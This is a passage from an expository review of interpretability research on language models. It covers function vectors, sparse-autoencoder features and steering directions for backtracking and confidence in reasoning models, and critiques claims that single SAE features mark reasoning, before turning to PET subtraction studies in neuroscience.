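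For each task, an SAE decomposed the average activation over many prompts into more than ten active features, most of them irrelevant. The SAE's reconstruction also affected the model less than the original average did. One likely reason is that SAEs learn from individual activations, which the average doesn't resemble. A standard search for a better sparse combination also failed to preserve the effect with few features.

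Kharlapenko and colleagues then stopped trying to reconstruct the vector and looked for a few features with the same effect on the model. Their cleaning algorithm starts with the strengths θ from the SAE and adjusts them to minimise

prediction loss when steering with Dθ + λ‖θ‖₁

The first term is low if steering makes the model give the right answers, and the second is the same sparsity penalty as in an SAE. Across several models and dictionaries, minimising the combined loss removed 50 to 80 per cent of the active features while preserving the vector's effect. The figure for Gemma 1 2B was 70 per cent, which would reduce a task vector with 12 active features to about four.

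The remaining features included some that Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, a feature for opposites is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. In prompts with examples, these features are active mostly on the arrows. Steering with one of them usually helped with a single task, but it only partly replaced the full task vector. Tasks that translate into English share a general translation feature, so each also needs a feature for the particular language. A dictionary can thus represent the choice of a task with a few features, sometimes by combining a general operation with a detail such as the language.

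The "task-execution" features do less than their name suggests. They act on the residual stream in the middle of the network, and later layers still have to compute the answer. When the researchers looked for the whole circuit in those later layers, they needed about 500 nodes, each representing one feature at one type of token (such as the arrows), to preserve 60 per cent of the model's performance on average. By this measure, performing a task takes hundreds of features, while selecting one takes only a few.

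Kharlapenko and colleagues also found task-detection features one layer before the task-execution features. The task-detection features are active on the answers in the prompt's examples, such as "cold" after "hot →". Removing them substantially weakened the matching task-execution features for most tasks. A task-execution feature therefore both triggers the task and is an intermediate result of recognising which task the prompt demonstrates.

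### A feature for functions that add

A dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, contains a feature for code functions that add numbers. If the code defines foo as x * y and bar as x + y, the feature is active on "bar" but not on "foo". It is also active on "bar" when bar has no plus sign but calls another function that adds. Tests like these are needed to call the feature a marker of addition, because they show that it depends on what a function does and not only on how it looks.

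To test the feature's effect, researchers showed the model a function that multiplies two numbers and asked for the output of foo(1, 2). Normally, the model answered 2. When they fixed the feature at five times its maximum strength, the model answered 3 and explained that foo returns the sum of its inputs. Without this intervention, the feature is among the ten most influential when the model works out the output of code with an adding function.

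This comes close to the test for a trigger described earlier, although a complete test would need many pairs of numbers. The model's explanation makes it unlikely that the feature merely favoured "3", but it suggests another interpretation, that the feature changed how the model read the code. A student who mistook the asterisk for a plus sign would also answer 3, using ordinary addition. In that case, the feature represents "this function adds", and the model adds because it relies on that information.

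### Backtracking before and after reasoning training

Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, often backtrack by abandoning one approach and trying another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) identifies directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Adding or subtracting a direction increased or decreased the corresponding behavior in two reasoning models on 50 new tasks.

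Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied where the backtracking direction comes from. Their reasoning model was trained from the base model Llama 3.1 8B on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They collected its solutions to 300 problems and had GPT-4o label the sentences in which it backtracked. To compute the direction, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average activation shortly before those sentences. Activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence, worked best.

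The researchers then ran the base model on the same solutions and computed a direction from its activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Both directions increased backtracking about equally in the reasoning model, but neither did in the base model. So the direction exists before reasoning training, but only the reasoning model responds to it by backtracking.

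Ward and colleagues' direction seems to produce more backtracking words through what later layers compute from it, rather than by directly making "wait" a likely next word. They took the dot product of their direction with the vectors that the model uses to score "wait" and "but". The direction from the base model didn't favour these words. Directions from later layers did, but were less effective for steering.

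The outcome measure leaves some room for doubt because it counts how often "wait" and "hmm" appear. The researchers read the sentences it picked out and judged about 83 per cent to be real backtracking. GPT-4o agreed with the measure in 63 per cent of cases without steering and 48 per cent at the highest steering strength, so some of the extra "waits" under strong steering may not have led to a new approach.

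Adding this direction makes the model backtrack, but its presence is not a reliable sign that the model is about to do so. The direction is present in many activations, and its strength doesn't closely track backtracking. The model sometimes backtracks without it, and sometimes continues without backtracking even when it is present. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together cause backtracking.

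### Confidence and commitment

A model's confidence in its answer may be one signal for backtracking. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models with 32 billion parameters. In 84 to 89 per cent of solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer but returned to it several times before stopping.

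The researchers computed two directions from these proposals. For the confidence direction, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. The commitment direction is the average activation for final proposals minus the average for earlier ones. The two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity that averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122 in the layers compared.

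The table shows how much each direction could change the models' behaviour, measured as the difference between steering one way and steering the other.

| Model | Direction | Probability of a backtracking word | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 59 points | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 56 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 65 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 64 points | 1.2 |
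| R1 Distill 32B | Confidence | 74 points | 6.1 |
| R1 Distill 32B | Commitment | 81 points | 0.6 |

Both directions control backtracking, but only the confidence direction has much effect on stated confidence. The confidence direction seems to act on an assessment that influences whether the model continues. The commitment direction seems to act closer to the choice between continuing and backtracking. Pushing the model away from commitment makes words such as "but" and "however" more likely, while the words most closely associated with the confidence direction include "flawless" and "questionable".

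The confidence direction also affected longer stretches of reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues steered towards confidence after an earlier proposal, the rest of the solution was 1,323 tokens shorter on average and contained about four fewer proposals. Steering towards doubt added 2,511 tokens and almost five proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case.

Cheng and colleagues caution that steering can change a behaviour without showing that the model normally controls it in the same way. In their experiments on R1 Distill, for example, adding the confidence direction had a large effect, but the direction's natural strength did not correlate with whether the model settled on its answer.

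*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives another example of different directions with similar effects. It describes vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning, each inserted at a single layer. Vectors at many layers performed similarly. But the change caused by an early vector spread out as it passed through the network and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. Finding one direction that starts a process is therefore weak evidence that the model has a single feature for it.

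### Representing an operation or selecting it

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* interprets its results as evidence that models encode reasoning mechanisms as directions. On this view, a direction that reliably makes a model backtrack in many contexts represents backtracking. Todd and colleagues also describe function vectors as representations of tasks, but say the vectors only trigger procedures that the model carries out elsewhere.

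The disagreement is partly about words. A number on a menu can stand for a curry and reliably get you one without containing the recipe, and in another restaurant the same number might get you soup. In the stored-program reply discussed earlier, a direction is also an instruction, so both sides can accept that a direction stands for an operation. The harder question is how much of the operation it contains. Experiments that change the input, the layer, the format or the model can help answer this.

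A function vector for opposites works on words that were not in the examples used to extract it, so it can't be a list of answers. It is also more than a preference for certain words. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 words as the original. For opposites, the substitute was right in 5 per cent of cases and the original in 48 per cent. The vector therefore carries information about the task, but it may only select a process that other parts of the model perform, since a vector that did so would also work on new words.

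*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) set a stricter test by moving an operation from one kind of symbol to another. Shan took Qwen 2.5 7B's activation when it was asked for the number before 3 and subtracted its activation when it was asked for the number after 3. Adding this difference when the model was asked for the letter after "i" should move its answer from "j" towards "h". This worked for one of 36 combinations of symbols, operations and prompt wording, and it beat controls that used random directions or the wrong operation. Shan didn't run this test on many of the other combinations because the model didn't answer the basic questions accurately enough. Shan also computed a separate difference for each number, so even the successful case doesn't give a single direction for "previous".

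Adding a direction could be enough for some tasks, such as turning "king" into "queen", but not for producing opposites. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would return to the starting point, so v would have to be zero. Later layers must therefore treat different words differently, even though the same vector is present each time. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors lose most of their effect when inserted late in the network, where few layers remain to carry out the task.

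**Composition.** If function vectors were arbitrary labels, like the numbers on a menu, adding them would be pointless. Todd and colleagues tried it with tasks on lists, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They built a vector for naming the capital of the last country:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

"First copy" is the task of repeating the first item, and "first capital" is the task of naming its capital. If each task's vector is the sum of one part that picks an item and another that specifies what to do with it, then adding the vectors for "last copy" and "first capital" and subtracting the one for "first copy" should leave the parts for "last" and "capital". The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on several such tasks.

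| Task for the last item | Ten examples | Its own function vector | Sum of other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum for capitals worked better than giving the model ten examples, so at least some of these vectors have parts that the model can recombine. Other sums hardly worked. The successes are evidence against treating the vectors as arbitrary labels, but they don't show that the vectors contain the procedures, since each part could instead select something the model already does. For example, the vector for "capital" depends on the model's stored information that the capital of France is Paris.

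If a function vector represents opposites in general, it should be similar however the examples are presented. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

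The researchers then looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. They summed these heads' outputs to get what they call concept vectors. The heads that best represented a relation across formats were mostly different from those with the strongest effect on the task. In each of the four models tested, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common.

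One prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. A function vector for opposites taken from open English questions raised that probability by 56 percentage points. The one from French questions favoured the beginnings of French words instead, and the one from multiple-choice questions favoured an opening bracket, as though the model were about to write "(a)". Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points regardless of the format they came from, but had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of opposites.

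Opiełka and colleagues found that the vectors that could start a task were tied to a format, while those that represented the relation more generally could only strengthen a task already present in the prompt. This is strong evidence that a direction can cause an operation without representing it abstractly. They don't know whether the two kinds of heads work together, one recognising the relation and the other applying it, or whether the concept heads are a backup.

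Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction is the clearest case of a signal that works only in a model with the mechanisms to act on it. If the direction contained the procedure for backtracking, it should have some effect in the base model too. It may instead represent something that both models can detect in a text, such as a sign of trouble. Training could then have taught the reasoning model to respond by trying another approach.

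Base models do respond to some directions for reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a very small SAE to sort reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 categories, then trained one steering vector per category for the corresponding base model. The base model wrote the solutions, but where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

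For four models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, this steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. The largest base model improved from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent on a set of school maths problems, close to the reasoning model's 97.2 per cent. The researchers steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the two models they checked perform worse than the base model alone, and choosing categories at random reduced the share of the gap closed to between 20 and 28 per cent.

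The method closed only about 11 per cent of the gap on average for models that learned by imitating another model's solutions. It closed almost none for the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, which was one of these cases. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use procedures it already has, while imitation also changes the procedures. They acknowledge that better vectors might close more of the gap for the imitating models, but both sets of results fit the idea that a vector can start only a process that the network's weights can already carry out.

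In this experiment, the reasoning model still had to determine when to apply each vector. Venhoff and colleagues suspect that this decision is hard to reduce to individual directions because it requires coordinating several operations over the course of a solution.

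## Features that mark a process: tests of claimed reasoning features

To monitor a model's reasoning, researchers need a marker, a feature that is active when the model reasons and inactive when it doesn't. A direction that starts a process may be a poor marker. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, for example, is often present when the model doesn't backtrack. Still, several groups report that SAEs find features for reasoning. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) states the assumption behind such searches, that each basic reasoning behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space.

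### How researchers select reasoning features

Most searches are contrastive, comparing each feature's activity on two kinds of text and keeping the features with the largest differences. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) compared feature activity near certain words with activity elsewhere in the text, using a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from Llama 3.1 8B. To find the words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words that DeepSeek-R1 used much more often, removed those common in books, and chose ten that suggest reasoning by expressing uncertainty ("perhaps"), reflection ("however") or exploration ("alternatively").

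They then gave each of the 65,536 features in their SAE a score:

score = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A share is the feature's average activation divided by the total of all features' average activations. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one. For example, if a feature accounts for 0.4 per cent of all activity near the words and 0.1 per cent elsewhere, its score is 0.3 when H is 1 and −0.1 when H is 0.

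Galichin and colleagues read the texts that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 features that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. All of these features are active near reasoning words, because the score was built to pick out features that are. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether a feature represents uncertainty or the words people use to express it.

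The researchers also steered with these features at twice their maximum natural strength. The table shows accuracy for some of them, with the model's average reasoning length (in thousands of tokens) in brackets. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, MATH-500 has 500 maths problems, and GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
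| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The abstract reports that steering improved accuracy by 2.2 points and made the reasoning 20.5 per cent longer, but these two MATH-500 figures come from different features. Steering feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain and made the reasoning only about 5 per cent longer, while steering feature 16778 produced the longest reasoning and a gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain on AIME came from feature 61104, which made the reasoning slightly shorter. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement.

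The gains are also uncertain. The researchers chose nine of the ten features they tested because steering with them improved accuracy on MATH-500, so the later results on the same problems are probably too favourable. The gain of 13.4 points on AIME amounts to four more correct answers. Even a reliable gain would be evidence that a feature triggers reasoning, not that it marks it. A feature that merely made "wait" more likely might also lengthen the reasoning.

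Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features at earlier stages of training. They trained an SAE on the base model with ordinary text, then continued its training with reasoning text, the reasoning model, or both. They counted a feature as present if the new dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. With the reasoning model and ordinary text, none of the 46 were present. With the base model and reasoning text, 4 per cent were. With the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51 or 60 per cent were, depending on which was introduced first. The researchers conclude that the features emerge only after reasoning training, but acknowledge that this method can miss features. Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in the same base model without using an SAE.

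Other studies select features in similar ways. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* first keeps only the features that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely, which eliminates over 99 per cent of the dictionary. It then selects those that control the strategy best, and reports a 7-point gain in accuracy from steering. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* extracts features from ordinary step-by-step solutions and uses them to steer the model.

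### Three criteria and a hundred candidates

The most thorough challenge to these claims is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It sets three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- **Specificity:** the feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- **No spurious correlation:** it is inactive on text that only contains typical phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
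- **Invariance:** its activity remains stable when a paraphrase changes the style but keeps the reasoning.

A feature that met all three criteria would be a good marker of reasoning in text. The criteria don't cover what the feature does in the network, so a feature could meet them without carrying out any reasoning, and a trigger could fail them.

To find candidates, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages each from a reasoning dataset and from ordinary web text, and cut them to 64 tokens. For each passage, they recorded a feature's strongest activation at any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

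d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / standard deviation

The standard deviation combines the spread within both groups. If a feature's activation averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5, d is 0.8, which is conventionally a large effect. The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d in each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset).

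Of the 22 configurations, the 14 main ones combine seven choices of model and layer with two datasets, one of difficult maths problems and one of general questions. Six more use three additional models, and two repeat one of the main configurations but rank features differently.

Many of these candidates were unpromising markers from the start. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations, so their activations on the two kinds of text overlapped considerably. In one configuration where Ma and colleagues ranked features by a related measure, a reasoning passage activated the selected features more strongly than an ordinary passage in about two thirds of comparisons, compared with half by chance. Which features were selected also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for maths were also in the top 100 for general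 questions. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists, while features for maths vocabulary or a writing style would explain the small overlap.

### Injecting tokens

To test for spurious correlation, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate feature was most active in the reasoning dataset. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary passages in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start or replacing words at random. They compared the results with those from 500 passages without insertions, again using Cohen's d, and classified each feature by the insertion method with the strongest effect.

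The table combines the results for the 1,400 candidates in the 14 main configurations.

| Response to inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weak | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 26% |

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates in each configuration responded at least weakly. Fewer candidates responded on average in the additional models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 67 per cent responded on one dataset and 83 per cent on the other. In two older Gemma models, 43 to 56 per cent responded, and at most 8 per cent responded strongly.

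Two of the main configurations, one for each dataset, used the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues trained. In these configurations, 77 per cent of the candidate features responded on the maths dataset and 59 per cent on general questions. Ma and colleagues chose the candidates by Cohen's d, so the results don't directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected by hand.

A response to a few words doesn't prove that a feature represents only those words. Inserting "bonjour", "merci" and "fromage" into an English article would probably make a feature for French more active, because French words are good evidence of French. In the same way, "wait, let me check" is evidence that a text contains reasoning, and a marker of reasoning might well respond to it. The size of the response therefore matters more than whether there is one. In one configuration, inserted tokens raised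 the median activation from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning text. The average rose from 417 to 550, almost the 558 measured on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate the averages.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

For features that didn't respond to tokens, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, search for counterexamples:

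1. Gemini receives the feature's strongest tokens and examples, and proposes what the feature detects.
2. It writes five passages without reasoning that fit this proposal and should activate the feature.
3. It paraphrases five of the feature's strongest reasoning examples so that the feature should stay inactive.
4. The researchers run these texts through the model under study and measure the feature's activation.
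5. The process repeats until at least three texts of each kind have succeeded, for up to ten rounds.
6. Gemini weighs all the evidence and classifies the feature.

If the feature's highest activation on reasoning text is 100, a passage without reasoning must activate it above 50 to succeed, and a paraphrase must keep its activation below 5.

In the main configurations, the researchers tested 248 features in this way, up to 20 per configuration. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. Another 126 tests in the remaining eight configurations also found none.

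The published examples show what many of these features respond to, and two are convincing cases of features for style. One is active on sentences that begin by stating a purpose and continue with words such as "first", "then" and "need to". It responds to advice for tourists on reaching a ruined temple as well as to a plan for answering a question. The other is active on first-person descriptions of a method with adverbs such as "effectively". In one of its strongest examples, Jane gives away 4 of her 7 stickers, but the feature was inactive on a paraphrase that solved the same problem without "I" or "first".

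Some other counterexamples are more debatable. Directions for crossing a mountain pass that give ordered steps and reasons for them are arguably a plan, so a planning feature should be active on them. Some paraphrases also leave out the reasoning. One feature's strongest examples include multiplying 63 by 400 in two steps, but a paraphrase counted against this feature states only that patterns and shortcuts make large multiplications easier. If the feature marks the act of breaking a problem into steps, it should be inactive on that sentence, which doesn't work through a problem.

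Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three top-ranked features. Accuracy on AIME was 26.7 per cent without steering and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent with it. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, though Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract. Steering at this strength probably disrupted the model's ability to give a usable answer. The experiment is too small to refute the gains that Galichin and colleagues found in another model with other features, and Ma and colleagues don't regard steering as a reliable test of what a feature represents.

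### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that offers a reason for these results. They represent an activation during reasoning as

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the wording and the order of steps. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over n dimensions at right angles to v. The dictionary is ideal, with one feature for v and one for each of the n dimensions, so it could reconstruct h perfectly if there were no penalty for using many features.

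With the usual penalty λ on the sum of the strengths, the best solution moves every strength towards zero by λ/2, and removes any strength smaller than that. If λ = 0.2b, each strength shrinks by 0.1b. A cue of strength b keeps 0.9b, or 81 per cent of its energy, which is the square of its strength. The varied part of the activation has the same total energy on average, but its n separate strengths are typically only b/√n each. The theorem says that the dictionary recovers at most this share of its energy on average:

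√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

| Dimensions (n) | Typical strength | u | Upper bound | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1b | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05b | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.033b | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The last column comes from an exact formula in the proof. With 900 dimensions, a strength must be more than three times its typical size to be kept. A similar bound holds for a dictionary that keeps only the K largest strengths. With K = 10 and 900 dimensions, it recovers at most 19 per cent of the varied part.

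The theorem is correct, but its model assumes the point in dispute, that the cue is the only direction all pieces of reasoning have in common. Suppose the network also had a direction r, at right angles to the others, that was active at strength b whenever it reasoned. If r had its own feature, then by the same calculation 81 per cent of its energy would be preserved, as it is for the cue. So the theorem explains why a dictionary might find only cues if reasoning has no direction of its own, but it gives no reason to think that reasoning lacks one. Ma and colleagues describe the model as a simplified motivation for their experiments and say that it doesn't fully describe how SAEs learn.

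### How far the negative result extends

The experiments are limited by small dictionaries and short passages. Most of the dictionaries have 16,384 features and the largest has 65,536, compared with 16 million in the dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. A small dictionary may have no room for a feature that is rarely active, even if the model has the direction. The passages are 64 tokens long, but a process can take hundreds. A passage might contain the second attempt at a proof but not the first, in which case the model could not recognize the backtracking from the text.

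The thresholds are strict, and features with a clear meaning might fail them too. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that most strongly activated a feature, then measured how often the feature was active on them. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored high on interpretability, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples.

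How much this baseline explains depends on how many attempts the search needed. Suppose a feature misses one paraphrase in ten at random. Over ten rounds of five paraphrases each, it has an 89 per cent chance of missing at least three. Over two rounds, the chance is only 7 per cent. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75 per cent of them failed within two. Occasional misses therefore can't explain most of the failures. However, Gemini avoided the style of the original examples by design, while Tian and colleagues had their model imitate it. A fairer baseline would apply Ma and colleagues' whole procedure to features with an undisputed meaning, such as those for Texas.

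Using a wider dictionary might not help, because Tian and colleagues found that features in wider dictionaries are active on a smaller share of similar texts. A wider dictionary could contain the missing reasoning feature, but it could also split that feature into several narrow ones, each of which would fail the paraphrase test.

The main limit is that all the selection and falsification tests measure activity on written reasoning. A model reading someone else's solution doesn't have to solve the problem itself. It can also reason without written steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it got from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A feature that marks this internal inference might be active on parts of the "non-reasoning" web text, since predicting the next word of a news story can require inference. Contrastive selection would then rank the feature too low to reach the later tests.

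Ma and colleagues restrict their conclusion to single features that researchers select by their activity and interpret as having one meaning. They don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning that goes with it. They also allow that information about reasoning may be distributed over many features or stored in a nonlinear form. They advise treating a difference in activity as a hypothesis to be tested.

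Some evidence supports the distributed option. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on many features at once to predict whether a step in a maths solution was correct. With features from an ordinary SAE, the best classifier was right 87 per cent of the time on MATH-500, compared with 71 per cent for a naive baseline. On easier school problems, the figures were 74 and 70 per cent. The classifiers used features of the completed step, so these results don't show that the model represented whether the step was correct before generating it.

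### A test with and without cues

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Ma and colleagues and separates cues from reasoning more carefully. The researchers had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction. They used 400 of them to choose one feature per dictionary, then fixed that feature and a cutoff for when it counts as active. For each of the other 100 passages, the model wrote two new texts. One kept the reasoning but dropped the typical words, and the other kept certain words but dropped the reasoning.

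They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens. One of the SAEs trained on averages had a feature that detected backtracking in 66 per cent of the texts without cues, while the features from two ordinary SAEs detected it in less than 5 per cent. This supports Ma and colleagues' suspicion about ordinary SAEs, but it is also evidence that a single feature can respond to backtracking without its usual vocabulary.

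The comparison puts the ordinary SAEs at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues took the words that activated those SAEs' features, removed them from one set of texts and inserted them into the other. They defend this choice by arguing that people searching for examples of reasoning will often face texts without such words. A fully balanced test would also use the words that most affect the new SAEs.

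The results for all five kinds of reasoning together are less impressive. Wang and colleagues average how often a feature is correctly active on cue-free texts and how often it is correctly inactive on cue-only texts. A feature that was never active would score 50 per cent, since it would be wrong on every cue-free text and right on every cue-only text. The two ordinary SAEs scored 47 and 26 per cent. One of the new designs scored between 59 and 64 per cent at three settings, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

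It is also unclear whether the backtracking feature marks a process in the model. Wang and colleagues' example of backtracking without cues describes travellers who find a route blocked and decide to try another. A model can represent that someone in a story has changed plans without changing its own approach to anything. The feature may therefore represent the idea of a revised plan, just as other features represent Texas or French. Wang and colleagues' definition of planning, organising actions toward a goal, is also about the text, and it would cover the mountain directions that Ma and colleagues count as non-reasoning.

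### Designing a fairer test

A better test would start with a process that the model itself carries out and researchers can check. Two-step inference within a single pass is suitable because it needs no written reasoning and has a known intermediate result. The prompts could vary the inference and the cue independently. The table illustrates this with made-up activations for three kinds of feature at the last token.

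| Prompt | Steps | Ideal marker | Cue feature | Mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state called Texas is | One | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Two | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, let me think. The capital of the state called Texas is | One | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Wait, let me think. The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Two | 5 | 4 | 10 |

For the mixed feature, the second step adds 5 and the cue adds 4. If researchers used token injection alone, they would probably class the feature as token-driven, even though it also tracks the inference. Using all four prompts lets them measure the two effects separately.

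**Matched prompts.** One pair of questions isn't enough, because the feature might respond to the word "Dallas" or "containing". The same pattern should hold for other subjects, such as when a question about a spider's legs is paired with one about the legs of "the animal that spins webs". Researchers should choose the feature and its cutoff on one set of subjects and test both on another, as Wang and colleagues did with their held-out passages.

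**Paraphrases.** Each paraphrase should require the same number of steps as the original prompt. "Dallas lies in a state whose capital is" still requires the model to work out the state, while a paraphrase that mentions Texas would not. Testing a feature with an undisputed meaning on the same number of paraphrases would show how many failures to expect from an ordinary feature.

To test a claimed marker of silent inference, researchers need to confirm that the model takes two steps, since it may have memorized some answers. Lindsey and colleagues did this by swapping "Texas" for "California". Researchers should also measure how much the answer depends on the intermediate result and how much on any shortcut. A good marker should be more active on questions where the answer depends more on the intermediate result.

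**Ablation.** Researchers should remove the feature while the model answers, and compare the effect with removing other features of similar strength. If the model then fails two-step questions on every subject but still answers one-step questions, the feature contributes to the inference. Removing a feature for Texas should affect only questions about Texas. If removing the feature changes nothing, it may still be a good marker, or other features may have the same effect. The test should therefore also remove groups of related features.

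## Localising mental operations in the brain

The search for a marker of reasoning has a precedent in cognitive neuroscience. For decades, researchers have scanned people who were reading, remembering or deciding, and have disagreed about whether a mental process has its own location in the brain. In an influential 1988 paper, *Localization of cognitive operations in the human brain*, Michael Posner, Steven Petersen, Peter Fox and Marcus Raichle argued that elementary operations are localised and that a task such as reading combines several of them. On this view, one area could recognise a word's form and another could retrieve its meaning, and there need not be a single area for reading.

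### Subtracting one task from another

Much of the early evidence came from positron emission tomography (PET). A volunteer receives a weakly radioactive tracer that travels in the blood, and blood flow increases in the parts of the brain that are more active. As the tracer decays, it produces pairs of photons that travel in opposite directions. A ring of detectors around the head registers the pairs, and a computer calculates where they came from.

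A single image is not very informative, because the whole brain is always active. As Smith and Jonides (1997) explain, researchers have to compare two conditions, and since the work of Posner and his colleagues they have typically done this by subtraction. Petersen, Fox and colleagues, in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, compared tasks of increasing complexity. Seeing or hearing words engaged visual or auditory areas, saying words engaged motor areas, and tasks that involved meaning or attention engaged further areas. For example, saying a verb that goes with a noun, such as "eat" for "cake", should differ from reading the noun aloud by one step:

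reading the noun = seeing + speaking
generating a verb = seeing + speaking + finding a verb
difference = finding a verb

The subtraction works only if adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. Suppose that in one region seeing the noun contributes 4 units of activity, speaking 3 and finding a verb 2. The difference is then 2, which is the contribution of finding a verb. But people who have to find a verb may look at the noun more attentively. If that raises the contribution of seeing to 5, the difference becomes 3, and a third of it comes from seeing the noun.

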